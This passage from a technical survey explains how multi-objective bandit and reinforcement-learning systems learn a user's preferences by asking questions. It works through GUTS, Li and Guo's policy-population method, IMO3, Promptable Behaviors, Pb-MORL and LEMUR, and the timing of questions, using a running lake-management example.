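The 2021 figures are more reliable because they come from 30 random bandits, while the 2018 figures come from only 5. In both versions, asking less often raised the regret only modestly. In 2018, for example, a cool-down of 20 removed 85% of the questions and raised the regret by about 21% over GUTS without a cool-down. Roijers and colleagues suggest that the system learns more about the arms while it waits, so each question becomes more informative. Cool-downs remove a smaller share of the questions in the 2021 version, probably because drawing one set of value vectors had already removed many unnecessary questions.

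The percentages don't show how many questions a user would face, but a cool-down of 20 limits the system to 23 questions in 500 pulls. If the shares in the table also refer to 500 pulls, GUTS without a cool-down asked on average no more than about 50 questions in 2021 and no more than about 160 in 2018. The two traffic experts in Amsterdam were satisfied after 20 and 22 pairwise queries, so even 50 would be a lot to ask of one person.

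Hotelling's test slightly but consistently reduced the number of questions without increasing regret. GUTS coped with noise in the answers of up to 10% of the best arm's utility, but at 20% a series of wrong answers could suddenly send it back to inferior arms. In 2018, Roijers and colleagues saw this in 3 of 20 runs, two of which recovered, and called GUTS robust. By 2021 they had seen it in many runs and described the method as unstable at the 20% noise level.

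The benchmark may also have high regret itself. Proofs that Thompson sampling has low regret depend on how the rewards are distributed. A nonlinear utility function turns Gaussian reward vectors into non-Gaussian utilities, so the proofs no longer apply. With six objectives, the benchmark's performance varied widely between runs, because some utility functions were steeper around an inferior arm than around the best one, which magnified small errors in the sampled values. A small gap to the benchmark therefore shows that learning the utility function added little regret, but the total regret could still be high.

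### Successors

Later work also learned about the arms and the user together, but changed how the system gets preference information. *Learning Multi-Objective Rewards and User Utility Function in Contextual Bandits* (Wanigasekara et al., 2019) applied the idea to search results, where the system also has the context of each request. The system learned how each user weighted the objectives from how people used it, without asking questions, and achieved better click-through rates than methods that learned no utility function. *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as GUTS, uses planning to decide when to ask the user questions, and aims to identify the best arm at the end.

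*Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (2025) returns to linear utility but lets the weights vary randomly from round to round around a fixed average. The learner chooses arms to suit those weights, and the utility of each pull represents the user's rating of it. The paper includes proven regret bounds, which Roijers and colleagues could not provide because Gaussian processes make the analysis hard.

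The most closely related recent paper is *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, by Cao, Shi and Shroff, from August 2026. Unlike in this report, "queries" in the title refers to requests the user makes. A traveller who asks for a "cheap and clean hotel" has named the two objectives that matter most, and the system treats this as evidence about the weights. In the model, a user mentions an objective more often if its weight is higher than the others.

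Such requests cannot determine the weights on their own, because adding the same amount to every weight changes none of the probabilities. Suppose one lake user has weights of 3 on irrigation and 1 on flood safety, and another has 5 and 3. (These weights need not sum to 1.) Both users would make the same requests equally often. But the first gets a utility of 32 from A and 30 from B, while the second gets 56 from A and 58 from B, so they need different policies. The algorithm, MO-PQUCB, gets the missing information from a numerical utility that it observes after every pull. If a person has to supply that number, the algorithm needs the kind of scores that ITS and GUTS avoid by asking for comparisons.

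Other recent work on multi-objective bandits either involves no user or assumes that the preferences are known. *Thompson Sampling for Multi-Objective Linear Contextual Bandit* (2025) uses posterior draws to estimate the Pareto front, picks a random arm from it, and measures success by how far the chosen arms fall short of the true front. All four lake policies are perfect by that measure, even though the user with w = 0.5 loses 2 units every year under D. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves how many pulls a system needs to identify the best arm or arms when it already knows how to rank value vectors. Extra objectives sometimes reduce that number, because each pull gives information about all of them.

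### What the bandit leaves out

The GUTS experiments used only simulated users, who answered instantly, had fixed preferences, and made random errors of the kind the response model assumes. In 2018, Roijers and colleagues planned to test GUTS on epidemic control or traffic and to build an interface for real users. The 2021 paper still listed real-world tests and an interface as future work. The regret measure also applies the utility function to an arm's average rewards, so it doesn't capture the harm to a user who cares about each year's outcome.

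Most of the tests had two objectives. With four and six objectives and a cool-down of 10, regret was still sub-linear, but the curves flattened less and the gap to the benchmark grew. A Gaussian process has to learn a function over a space that gains a dimension with every objective, while the benchmark is given the function. The Amsterdam traffic problem has 11 objectives, far more than any of these tests.

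The biggest simplification is that a bandit has no states. Earlier pulls don't affect later ones, and the arms are a short list known from the start. If the lake has 10 possible water levels and the operator picks one of three release rates each month, a policy for the year sets a rate for each level in each month. There are 3¹²⁰ such policies, or about 10⁵⁷, too many to try each one even once. The system has to work out from individual months which releases led to a flood or a dry summer, and apply what it learns to policies it has never tried. Finding the best arm for a sampled utility function takes one pass through a list of 20, but finding the best policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem. ITS and GUTS search for the best arm twice per round, and doing the same for policies would be far too slow without shortcuts.

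## How are preferences learned while whole policies are trained?

In full reinforcement learning, the system has to train a policy before anyone can judge it, whereas in a bandit it can show the user any arm immediately. Training a policy can take millions of steps of simulated experience, and if each question compared two freshly trained policies, 40 questions would take 80 training runs. Researchers avoid most of this training by reusing partly trained policies, records of past decisions, or a single network whose behavior changes with the weights on the objectives.

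### Steering a population of policies

*Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Guo, 2024) trains a population of policies and uses the user's answers to decide where to direct training effort. Its design has the same modular pattern as the evolutionary system of Li, Lai and Yao.

Before asking the user anything, the system spreads preference weights evenly, with six sets for two objectives and 21 for three, and trains one policy for each set. At the lake, the irrigation weights would be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Perfect training would give D at 0, B at 0.6, and A at 0.8 and 1. At 0.2 and 0.4, two neighbours tie exactly. Li and Guo added this seeding phase because asking from the start had not worked in their preliminary experiments. The first policies were so far from the Pareto front that comparing them could mislead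 the user. Seeding takes 5% of the training steps in their robot tasks and 1% in their energy task.

After that, the system asks one question per round, in which the user compares two policies and may call them equally good. The first few pairs are random, because there are no answers yet to estimate utility from. Later pairs are the two policies with the highest scores. A policy's score is its estimated utility plus a bonus, which is larger when the estimate is uncertain and when the user has rarely seen the policy.

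This rule takes little compute and tends to show the user good policies, but it doesn't optimize for how useful the question is. In the lake posterior with five possible weights, B and C had the highest expected utilities after two answers. Without the bonus, the system would therefore ask about B and C, which would add 0.07 to the expected utility of the recommendation, whereas asking about A and D would add 0.23.

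The preference model is a Gaussian process with a probit response model, much like the one Zintgraf and colleagues used.

### From answers to new training runs

The system has to turn the learned utility function into weights to guide further reinforcement learning. After each answer, it ranks the population by estimated utility, again with a bonus for uncertainty, and keeps the top 80% of the policies with their weights. It then generates a finer grid of evenly spaced weights, moves each one part of the way towards the nearest kept weight, and picks some of the results at random. It gives each new weight to a copy of a randomly chosen surviving policy, so no run starts from scratch.

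Suppose the lake system drops the policy it trained with weight 0 and moves each new weight halfway to the nearest surviving weight. A new weight of 0.55 moves to 0.575, because the nearest surviving weight is 0.6. A new weight of 0 moves to 0.1, so the system still explores that end of the front a little. Li and Guo added these new weights because training only with the surviving ones could get stuck in local optima.

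The system then trains all the policies in parallel with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. The policy with weight 0.575 receives 0.575 times the irrigation reward plus 0.425 times the flood-safety reward. PPO makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, but limits how far one update can go. It maximises

E[min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)],

where ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and Â estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain in that update.

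In the robot tasks, the whole process takes 8 million steps and 40 questions. If the system evenly divides the steps that remain after seeding, about 190,000 steps of training follow each question.

One limitation comes from combining a flexible preference model with linear training rewards. The Gaussian process could learn that a lake user likes policy E, with value vector (6, 7), best. But no linear weighting makes E the best policy, so training would not target it. Li and Guo note that their framework accepts other ways of combining the objectives, though their main experiments use weighted sums.

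### Results for users with one priority

Li and Guo tested the method on seven tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to move. Most tasks trade off forward speed against energy use. The Ant task trades off speed in one direction against speed in another, and the two Hopper tasks also include jumping height as an objective. An eighth task involves controlling three microgrids (small power networks), two of which can store energy. Its objectives are the benefit to the main grid, the benefit to the microgrids and the amount of stored energy.

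The simulated user in each test cared about only one objective. Li and Guo measured how far the best policy fell short of a very high target on that objective (10,000 in the MuJoCo tasks). The next table shows some of these shortfalls converted back into scores, averaged over 10 runs.

| Task | What the user wants | Li and Guo | Best method that ignores preferences | Best rival that uses preferences |
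|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Speed along the x-axis | 2,291 | 2,205 | 1,645 |
| Humanoid | Forward speed | 7,638 | 6,204 | 4,401 |
| Hopper, two objectives | Jumping height | 5,413 | 5,097 | 5,070 |
| Hopper, three objectives | Jumping height | 5,654 | 5,175 | 4,737 |
| Walker2d | Low energy use | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Their method was best or tied for best in all 18 combinations of task and preferred objective. On the easier tasks, its best policy was hardly better than the other methods' best, but the rest of its population was much closer to what the user wanted. On Humanoid, its average policy scored 7,417 on forward speed, compared with 4,934 and 4,217 for the two methods that ignored preferences.

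These users make the results hard to interpret. A user who cares about only one objective has a linear utility with all the weight on that objective, so their best policy lies at one end of the front. At the lake, such a user wants A or D. They don't need a compromise, and an ordinary single-objective learner would already be training for the right goal. The gains on Humanoid therefore show that the answers can direct training effort to the right end of the front, but not that the method can find the best policy for a user who prefers a compromise such as B.

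A second experiment replaced the Gaussian process with either a ranking version of the support vector machine or a model that learned linear weights. For forward speed on Humanoid, the score fell from 7,638 to 3,676 with the support vector machine and 764 with linear weights. Li and Guo conclude that learning weights is less reliable than learning preferences over value vectors. That is surprising, because linear weights describe these simulated users perfectly. A likelier explanation for the gap is that the Gaussian process also estimates its own uncertainty, which helps the system explore. Li and Guo give this as one reason it generally outperformed the support vector machine, which was very slightly ahead in two of the 18 cases.

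Cutting the number of questions from 40 to 20 made no significant difference, but cutting it to 10 led to clearly worse policies on some tasks, such as Walker2d with a preference for low energy use.

The 2026 version of *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds a simulated four-legged robot and compares the method with eight other algorithms, up from seven. The robot test is closer to the real purpose of elicitation, because "running like a dog" is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. The method found gaits that looked more natural, used less energy and matched human preferences better than those found by existing methods.

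### Judging policies from old records

Testing even one new policy on a working system can be slow or risky. *IMO3* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual practice in industry, where a designer proposes a policy, runs it on live traffic for perhaps two weeks, looks at the results and tries again. Its method estimates the value vectors of new policies from records of an old one, so the designer can answer questions about policies that nobody has run.

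One of the estimators they use, inverse propensity scoring, reweights the records. Suppose the lake operator used to open the gates wide on 20% of rainy days, and a new policy would do so on 60%. Each record of such a day then counts three times. On the other rainy days the old probability was 80% and the new one is 40%, so those records count half. In general,

V̂(π) = (1/N) Σⱼ min{M, π(aⱼ | xⱼ) / π₀(aⱼ | xⱼ)} rⱼ,

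where N is the number of records, π₀ is the old policy, and xⱼ, aⱼ and rⱼ are the situation, action and reward vector in record j. The cap M matters when the old policy rarely took an action. If the operator had opened the gates on only 1% of rainy days, each of those records would count 60 times, and a few lucky days could decide the estimate. A cap of 10 makes the estimate steadier but biased.

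The system draws many random sets of weights and uses its estimates to find the best policy for each. It then chooses how often to ask about each candidate policy to minimize the largest uncertainty in any candidate's predicted utility. The designer sees one value vector at a time and says whether it is acceptable, and the probability of a yes follows a logistic curve. After the last question, the system fits linear weights to the answers and computes the best policy for those weights. Wang and colleagues also tried versions that adapted the questions along the way, but none did better.

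They prove that, with high probability, the selection loss is at most

L exp(−Δ²c²T / 2g) + 2‖θ‖ √(dM² log(2d/δ) / 2N).

The first term comes from the questions. L is the number of candidates, T is the number of questions, and Δ is the gap in utility between the best candidate and the next best. The number c is larger when the answers respond more sharply to utility, and g measures the uncertainty left by the choice of questions. This term shrinks exponentially as the designer answers more questions. The second term comes from the records, and asking more questions does not reduce it. Here d is the number of objectives, θ is the vector of true weights, and δ sets the chance that the bound fails. With two objectives, M = 10, δ = 0.05 and weights of length 1, the second term is 0.42 for 10,000 records and 0.042 for a million, on a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1. The bound also assumes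 that utility is linear and that the best policy according to the estimates is among the candidates.

*IMO3* handles only decisions that don't affect later situations, such as which page to show each visitor. Managing the lake is harder because water released in May is no longer available in July. The reweighting would have to multiply twelve monthly ratios together, and if each ratio were 3, a single year's record would get a weight of more than 500,000.

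### One policy for every set of weights

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) does all the training before a user is involved. The policy is a single network that takes the preference weights as input, along with what the robot sees. In each training episode, the system draws random weights and uses them to calculate the policy's reward. In the lake example, one network would learn to act like B when the input weight is 0.5 and like A when it is 0.7. A new user requires no further training because the system only has to find the right weights.

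The robot moves through simulated houses, either to find an object or to get as far as possible from where it started. If a child is asleep, suitable weights might be 0 for speed, 0.3 for exploring the house and 0.7 for avoiding collisions. If the user is in a hurry, speed gets all the weight.

Hwang and colleagues compare several ways to find the user's weights on the objectives. The user can steer the robot through a task, and the system looks for the weights under which the trained policy would have been most likely to take the same actions. It minimises −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, w) over w, where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the user's action, and w contains one weight for each of at most five objectives. The user can also compare recorded runs, and the system fits the weights to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. Or the user can describe what they want in words, and ChatGPT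 turns the description into weights using six worked examples from human experts.

Comparisons worked best, and in a human evaluation, comparing two groups of runs was 17.8% more effective than comparing two single runs. All the runs in a group come from the same weights, so the user sees a consistent difference in style. Groups also reduce the risk that the user judges a policy by one unusual run. In the earlier airport example, a single recorded drive shows an accident 20% of the time, while a group of five drives includes at least one accident 67% of the time.

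The approach depends on how well one network covers all the trade-offs. If the lake network had never learned to behave like B, even perfect knowledge of w would not help the user with w = 0.5. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* that agents trained for several objectives often cover only a limited part of the Pareto front and lack precise control over the trade-off. They propose a training method to give users finer control.

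Later work also lets the weights change while the policy is running. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a probability distribution over the weights, updates it from recent experience, and feeds the inferred weights to its policy. In simulated queues, mazes and control tasks where events changed the objectives, the system did better after each change than agents with fixed weights. But it infers the weights from the reward vectors it collects, not from users' answers, so it learns what the situation calls for, which may differ from what a particular user wants.

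### Learning the rewards as well as the policies

All these systems receive or estimate a separate reward for each objective. In Pb-MORL, the method of Mu and colleagues, the rewards themselves come from a teacher who compares short stretches of behaviour under stated weights. The system fits a network r̂ that predicts a reward vector for every action in every situation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the teacher prefers stretch 1 to stretch 0 with probability

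P₁ = exp(w·R̂₁) / [exp(w·R̂₀) + exp(w·R̂₁)],

where R̂₀ and R̂₁ are the sums of the predicted reward vectors over each stretch. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of

−[(1 − p) log(1 − P₁) + p log P₁],

where p is 1 if the teacher chose stretch 1, 0 if they chose stretch 0, and 0.5 if they had no preference.

Asking the teacher to compare stretches under different weights lets the model learn the objectives separately. If the weights were always equal, it would learn only the sum of the two rewards. Suppose the network currently predicts totals of (3, 1) for stretch 0 and (1, 2) for stretch 1. With equal weights, the weighted totals are 2 and 1.5, and the model gives stretch 0 a 0.62 probability of being preferred. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted totals are 1.4 and 1.8, and the probability falls to 0.40. If the teacher prefers stretch 0 both times, the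 second answer produces a larger loss, and training on both answers raises the predicted second reward of stretch 0 relative to stretch 1 more than training on the first answer alone.

Mu and colleagues train the policy with envelope Q-learning, in which one network learns to predict the future reward vector of each action for any weights. When the algorithm updates its predictions for one set of weights, it can use a better outcome learned under another. For example, if a lake system had found B while training with w = 0.6, it could use B immediately for w = 0.5. Mu and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards match the teacher's preferences perfectly, optimising those rewards gives the optimal policies.

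They tested the method on standard multi-objective tasks, on managing a system with several energy sources and on simulated highway driving. It did about as well as an "oracle" trained on the true rewards on the standard tasks, and better than the oracle on the other two. No method should beat an oracle that has fully optimised the true rewards, so the learned rewards were most likely easier to learn from within the available training time.

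*LEMUR* replaces the single teacher with several conflicting ones, such as one who cares mostly about a robot's speed and another mostly about its energy use. The system first explores without any teacher, earning a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen, so it has varied behaviour to show the teachers. It then fits each teacher's reward model with the same cross-entropy loss. Whenever the models change, it recalculates the rewards for all its stored experience.

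Each policy in the population trains on its own weighted sum of the teachers' rewards, and all of them learn from the shared store of experience. The system adjusts the weights during training to spread the policies over the achievable trade-offs, and returns all the policies at the end.

The experiments covered a lunar lander, two simulated running bodies and a robot arm that closes a drawer, with five runs each. Among the methods without access to the true rewards, *LEMUR* came closest to the oracle on both objectives at once, and it beat baselines that merged the conflicting answers into a single reward model. Asking about the most uncertain pairs instead of random ones improved the results only modestly.

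The main version of the algorithm needs each teacher's own trade-off between the underlying rewards as an input, and teachers must judge under a slightly different trade-off in every question. People who can't state their weights could hardly take part. *LEMUR* also includes a simpler version, which uses ordinary reward models that don't depend on weights and still learned effective compromises.

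Neither method infers one user's unknown trade-off in the way that Li and Guo's does.

| Method | Rewards for each objective | Trade-off | What the answers teach the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Guo | Known | Unknown | The user's utility function |
| *IMO3* | Estimated from records | Unknown | The user's linear weights |
| *Promptable Behaviors* | Known | Unknown | The weights to feed to a trained policy |
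| Pb-MORL | Unknown | Stated in each question | The rewards |
| *LEMUR* | Unknown | Left open between teachers | One reward model per teacher |

If the lake's farmers and shore residents were the teachers, *LEMUR* might return policies like A, B, C and D. Someone would still have to choose one, and a system could help by asking that person the kinds of questions described in earlier sections.

Another way to settle the trade-off is to fix a standard of fairness in advance. *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward for each objective from comparisons based on overall welfare and trains the policy to maximise a welfare function that balances efficiency and equity. The method remained effective when the simulated teachers were short-sighted or made errors.

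### Reward functions from language models

A language model can sometimes write the missing rewards. *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)* (Liu, Kong and Zhang, 2026) uses one to generate several reward functions for a task, each covering part of what good behaviour involves, and then fits the weights that combine them to human preferences. This reduces the problem to the easier one of learning unknown weights for known rewards. The combined rewards led to better performance than expert-designed rewards on most of the tasks. However, if the language model leaves out something the user cares about, no choice of weights can add it.

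The same idea can personalise a language model's answers. In reward factorization, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) model each user's reward as a weighted combination of shared reward functions, then infer a new user's weights from a few comparisons.

Language models can also take instructions directly, but the results are less reliable. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2024), a language model sets the gait of a small four-legged robot by choosing its speed, its pitch and the pattern in which its feet touch the ground. One round of verbal feedback from users improved the robot's behaviour only 40% of the time. The paper's method combines the language model with users' comparisons, and in a user study people preferred its gaits to those of the baseline methods about 77% of the time, plus or minus about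 11 percentage points.

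## Should the user be asked before, during or after learning?

*Promptable Behaviors* trains its policy first and questions the user afterwards, while Li and Guo's system spreads 40 questions over a single training run. The timing affects how much training is wasted and whether the user judges real options or imagined ones.

### The best case for each timing

Asking first can save the most training. Suppose a lake user with linear utility says that an imaginary result of (3, 0) is better than one of (0, 2). Then 3w is greater than 2(1 − w), so w is above 0.4. Of the four lake policies, only A and B can be best, so the system doesn't have to train C or D. But this reasoning only works if utility is linear. A user who insists on at least 7 for flood safety would find both results unacceptable, and their answer would be little help in predicting how they would choose between real policies.

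A system that asks the user before learning also has to rely on its estimate of their preferences. Astudillo and Frazier (2019), in *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning*, warn against treating an estimated utility function as exact. If the system estimates w as 0.7 when it is really 0.5, it trains only policy A, so the user loses 1 unit of utility and cannot switch to policy B.

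If the system asks after learning, every option it shows is one it has already learned, and the user can answer in one sitting without waiting for training. But the system must first learn a whole front, which grows quickly with the number of objectives. Li and Guo's grid has 21 sets of weights for three objectives. At the same spacing, it would have 3,003 for the 11 objectives of the Amsterdam traffic problem.

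Asking during learning lets the user's early answers narrow the search and later answers address policies that have already been learned. However, the user has to be available while training runs. If each interval of 190,000 training steps between Li and Guo's questions took an hour, the user would be on call for about 40 hours to do a few minutes' work.

### A controlled test

Reymond and colleagues compared the three timings in bandits with two objectives. All three had the same number of pulls and the same number of questions, and could not trade one for the other. Only the final recommendation counted, so pulling a poor arm carried no direct penalty. The simulated users had linear utilities. About 40% of the arms in each bandit were not dominated by any other arm, so the best arm depended on the user.

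All three versions picked arms by top-two Thompson sampling, with random draws that work as in Interactive Thompson Sampling. Half the time, the system pulls the arm that comes out best. Otherwise it draws again until a different arm comes out best, and pulls that one. Most pulls therefore help distinguish the leading arm from its closest rival. The questions serve the same purpose, since the user compares the sampled vectors of the two highest-ranked arms.

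The next table gives the results of 100,000 runs on 10,000 random bandits, along with two benchmarks.

| Version | Runs that identified the best arm | Bandits where this timing did best |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pulls for every arm, then questions | 66.96% | – |
| All questions last | 67.80% | 0.11% |
| All questions first | 72.70% | 13.53% |
| Questions spread evenly | 75.07% | 86.38% |
| Utility known from the start | 83.29% | – |

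Asking the user after learning was hardly better than pulling every arm equally often. Without information about the user's preferences, any undominated arm could be the best, so the system has to learn about all of them. By the time the user answers, it has no pulls left to examine the few arms that could still be the best.

In the lake example, suppose the system has 40 years to test policies, and yearly rewards have a standard deviation of 5 on each objective. If it tests all four policies for 10 years each, each average reward has a standard error of about 1.6. If the user's early answer rules out C and D, the system can test A and B for 20 years each, which reduces the standard error to about 1.1.

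The version that asked first had no data on the arms, so its questions compared random vectors. Reymond and colleagues concede that these vectors were unrealistic, but they were varied enough to narrow down the weights. A simulated user with linear utility judges an impossible vector as easily as an achievable one, so the experiment doesn't test the main objection to asking first. A simulated user is also always available, so the experiment doesn't test the main objection to asking during learning either. The poor result for asking last depends less on the simulated user, because it comes from how the system allocated its pulls. With enough pulls to measure every arm accurately, though, asking last would lose very little.

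### Letting the system choose the moment

Even spacing still fell about 8 percentage points short of knowing the utility function, and Reymond and colleagues thought better timing could close part of that gap. Their planner, Monte-Carlo Bayesian Utility Learning (MCBUL), treats a question as one more action alongside the arms. At the lake it would have five actions: run one of the four policies for a year, or ask the user something. Before each action, it simulates the rest of the session many times:

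1. Draw an imaginary bandit and an imaginary user from the current posteriors.
2. Follow a promising sequence of actions through a tree of the sequences tried so far, with a bonus for those rarely tried, and add one new step at the end.
3. Use up the remaining pulls and questions by a fixed rule.
4. Score the final recommendation, and credit the score to every action in the sequence.

The system then takes the first action with the highest average score, updates its posteriors with the real result, and starts again. Because rewards are continuous, two simulated pulls never give the same vector, so without grouping, the tree would stop growing after one action. MCBUL therefore sorts similar rewards into bins, which become narrower as it learns about an arm.

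Reymond and colleagues tried two scores. The simpler one is 1 if the recommended arm is the best arm in the imaginary bandit and 0 otherwise. The other measures confidence. At the end of the simulated session, the system draws 1,000 samples from its posteriors and records how often the leading arm is best.

On a second set of 30 bandits, MCBUL with the confidence score found the best arm in 78.38% of runs, compared with 74.48% for even spacing and 85.26% when the utility function was known. Better timing thus closed a little over a third of the gap between even spacing and knowing the utility function. MCBUL beat even spacing on all 30 bandits with the confidence score, but on only 22 with the simpler score and ten times as many simulations.

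The method needs a lot of computation. The 78.38% result took 100,000 simulated sessions before each pull or question, or 100 million posterior draws per decision. Reymond and colleagues report the number of simulations but not the running time, and say that the method works poorly with many arms or objectives. The method represented the user by 100 evenly spaced sets of weights. The same spacing would take about 5,000 sets for three objectives and 170,000 for four. Planning on this scale makes sense when one pull is a year at a real lake, because a computer can easily spend a day on the decision. When a pull is a quick simulation, the computing time would probably be better used for more pulls.

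*When to Elicit Preferences in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda and Branke, 2023) uses a planner that looks only one step ahead. It estimates how much one more design test and one more question would each raise the expected utility of the recommendation, divides each gain by its cost, and picks the option with the higher ratio. In the lake example with five possible weights, the best third question added about 0.23. If another year of trials would add 0.10, the system should ask the question if both cost the same, but run the trial if the question costs three times as much.

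In their tests, questions and design evaluations shared a limit of 30, so each question meant one fewer evaluation. The problems had two objectives, and the simulated users made no errors. About four questions were enough when the front was narrow, and wider fronts needed more. The planner chose a sensible number of questions without having it set in advance, and mostly matched or beat the best fixed schedule.

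Timing mattered less than in the bandit test. With randomly chosen pairs, asking at regular intervals was only slightly better than asking at the end, and choosing informative pairs helped more. One likely reason is that evaluating a design also gives the system information about similar designs, so exploring the whole front wastes less effort than it does with unrelated arms.

### Questions in the middle of a search

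Benabbou and Perny (2015), in *Incremental Weight Elicitation for Multiobjective State Space Search*, ask the user questions while a route planner is searching. Each road has several costs, such as time and risk, and the user's total cost is a weighted sum with unknown weights. The planner builds routes step by step and drops a partial route if, for every set of weights still possible, some other route to the same point has a lower total cost. This is safe because any continuation adds the same cost to every route that reaches that point. Each answer rules out some weights, which lets the planner drop more routes.

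*Interactive Resolution of Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization Problems by Incremental Elicitation* (Benabbou and Perny, 2018) gives a small example of how one answer can make another question unnecessary. The user prefers a route with costs (1, 8) to one with costs (5, 4), so the weight on the first cost must be at least 1/2. For such weights, a third route with costs (9, 2) has a weighted total of at least 5.5, while the preferred route's is at most 4.5. The planner can therefore discard the third route without asking about it.

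The 2015 paper compared three strategies. The first asks the user only after finding the whole front. The second asks whenever the planner is unsure which partial route to extend, and the user compares optimistic estimates of where those routes will lead. The third asks only when the planner has completed a route that might beat the best one so far. All three choose questions by minimax regret and stop once the largest possible loss is below 0.01. The table gives averages over 30 runs with simulated users who had linear preferences and made no errors.

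| Objectives | Points on the map | Front first | Asking about partial routes | Asking about finished routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 3.7 questions, 0.02 min | 6.3 questions, 0.5 min | 3.5 questions, 2.9 min |
| 3 | 200 | 8.3 questions, 1.3 min | 12.5 questions, 1.1 min | 6.8 questions, 25.1 min |
| 4 | 200 | 12.5 questions, 131.5 min | 17.9 questions, 1.5 min | 10.2 questions, 78.2 min |
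| 5 | 200 | 23.5 questions, 192.7 min | 28.1 questions, 2.2 min | 13.1 questions, 603.2 min |
| 3 | 500 | 11.5 questions, 28.8 min | 10.6 questions, 5.8 min | 8.3 questions, 154.4 min |

Both strategies in the last two columns ask during the search, but one saves computation time and the other saves questions. With five objectives, asking about partial routes took about five more questions than building the front first, but cut the computation from over three hours to about two minutes. Asking about finished routes saved the user ten questions but took ten hours. It also lets the user compare routes that exist, whereas the estimates for partial routes may be better than any achievable route.

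The 2018 paper applied the same idea to other problems. Connecting 100 sites in a network under four objectives took an average of 20.4 questions with a tolerance of 0.05 and 12.1 with 0.1. Matching agents to tasks under five objectives took up to 20.4 questions with a tolerance of 0.01. A tolerance of 0.05 reduced that to 15.7 but raised the computing time from 540 to 701 minutes, because fewer answers leave more possibilities to search. Benabbou and Perny also extended the route planner to nonlinear preferences in *Combining Preference Elicitation and Search in Multiobjective State-Space Graphs*, but they report that it needed more questions and more time than with linear ones.

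Policies are harder than routes because their outcomes are uncertain. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, Benabbou and Perny work backwards through a tree of decisions and chance events. A tree with d levels can have on the order of 2 to the power 2ᵈ policies that might be best, which is about 4 billion for d = 5. At each decision, the system asks questions until it can discard all but one plan. To hold the total loss to δ, it allows each decision a loss of at most δ/η, where η is the largest number of decisions on any path through the tree. It learns about the user's utility for outcomes such as profits by asking them to compare a certain outcome with a gamble. It doesn't ask about whole policies because people find such complicated gambles hard to compare.

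A question can also come too early within a search. Value iteration finds the best action in each situation by repeatedly updating estimates of future reward. In an interactive version by Weng and Zanuttini, the system asks the user whenever it can't tell which of two value vectors is better. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* postpones the question until the system has computed the vectors for all the actions. If the third action turns out to beat the first two, the user doesn't need to compare those two. The system also tolerates small mistakes in the early rounds, when the estimates will change anyway, and allows less error later. Together with a rule for asking the most informative questions first, these changes significantly reduced the number of questions.

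All these methods use exact calculations to discard options. A reinforcement learner usually can't make such calculations, so it may need to ask the user a different number of questions.

### Choosing from a finished front

*Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization* (Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo, 2025) presents a method that can question the user during or after the search. It can search all possible designs while it questions the user, or consider only a front that another algorithm has already found. In both cases it models utility as a Gaussian process over value vectors, with a logistic response model. Each question shows the user the pair with the highest expected utility of selection, the quantity Viappiani and Boutilier used to link good recommendations with good questions.

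When the questions end, the system offers a short menu instead of a single option and chooses it using the same quantity. In the lake example, the best menu of two was A and C, worth 7.36. Adding B raises the value to 7.51, and adding D as well raises it only to 7.57. The system builds the menu greedily, one option at a time. Under standard conditions, this guarantees at least 63% of the value of the best menu of the same size. In the lake example, it would pick B, then C, then A, so its menu of two (B and C) would be slightly worse than A and C, but its menu of three would be the best.

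The next table describes the main tests, in which simulated users answered without error and the system recommended one option. Each session began with random pairs, followed by 50 chosen pairs.

| Problem | Objectives | Simulated user's utility | Questions | Which timing did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ7 | 3 | Linear | 62 | Choosing from a finished front |
| DTLZ2 | 6 | Distance from an ideal point | 70 | The front led early, asking during the search won |
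| Car design | 9 | Sum of piecewise linear curves | 66 | The front led early, asking during the search won |
| WFG3 | 9 | Exponential | 80 | Asking during the search, by a wide margin |

With three objectives, the front was good enough that the system only had to find the right point on it. With more objectives, the front gave the system a head start, but progress soon stopped because no question can lead to a design that the front doesn't contain. For these problems, 2,500 generations of evolutionary search produced a front of up to 1,500 designs. A front with nine objectives can have eight dimensions, so 1,500 points spread evenly over it would come to only two or three along each dimension.

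The tests probably overstate the benefit of asking during the search. Huber and colleagues assume that computing a design's value vector takes little computation, so the system could look through many designs before every question. A reinforcement learner would often have to train new policies to do the same. The tests also used far more questions than the 20 or so pairwise questions that satisfied the Amsterdam traffic experts.

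In tests with menus of 1, 4 and 16 options, larger menus helped most when the system had asked few questions or the answers were noisy. The score assumes that the user finds the best option on the menu, which is a substantial task with 16 options and nine objectives.

### When one front can serve many users

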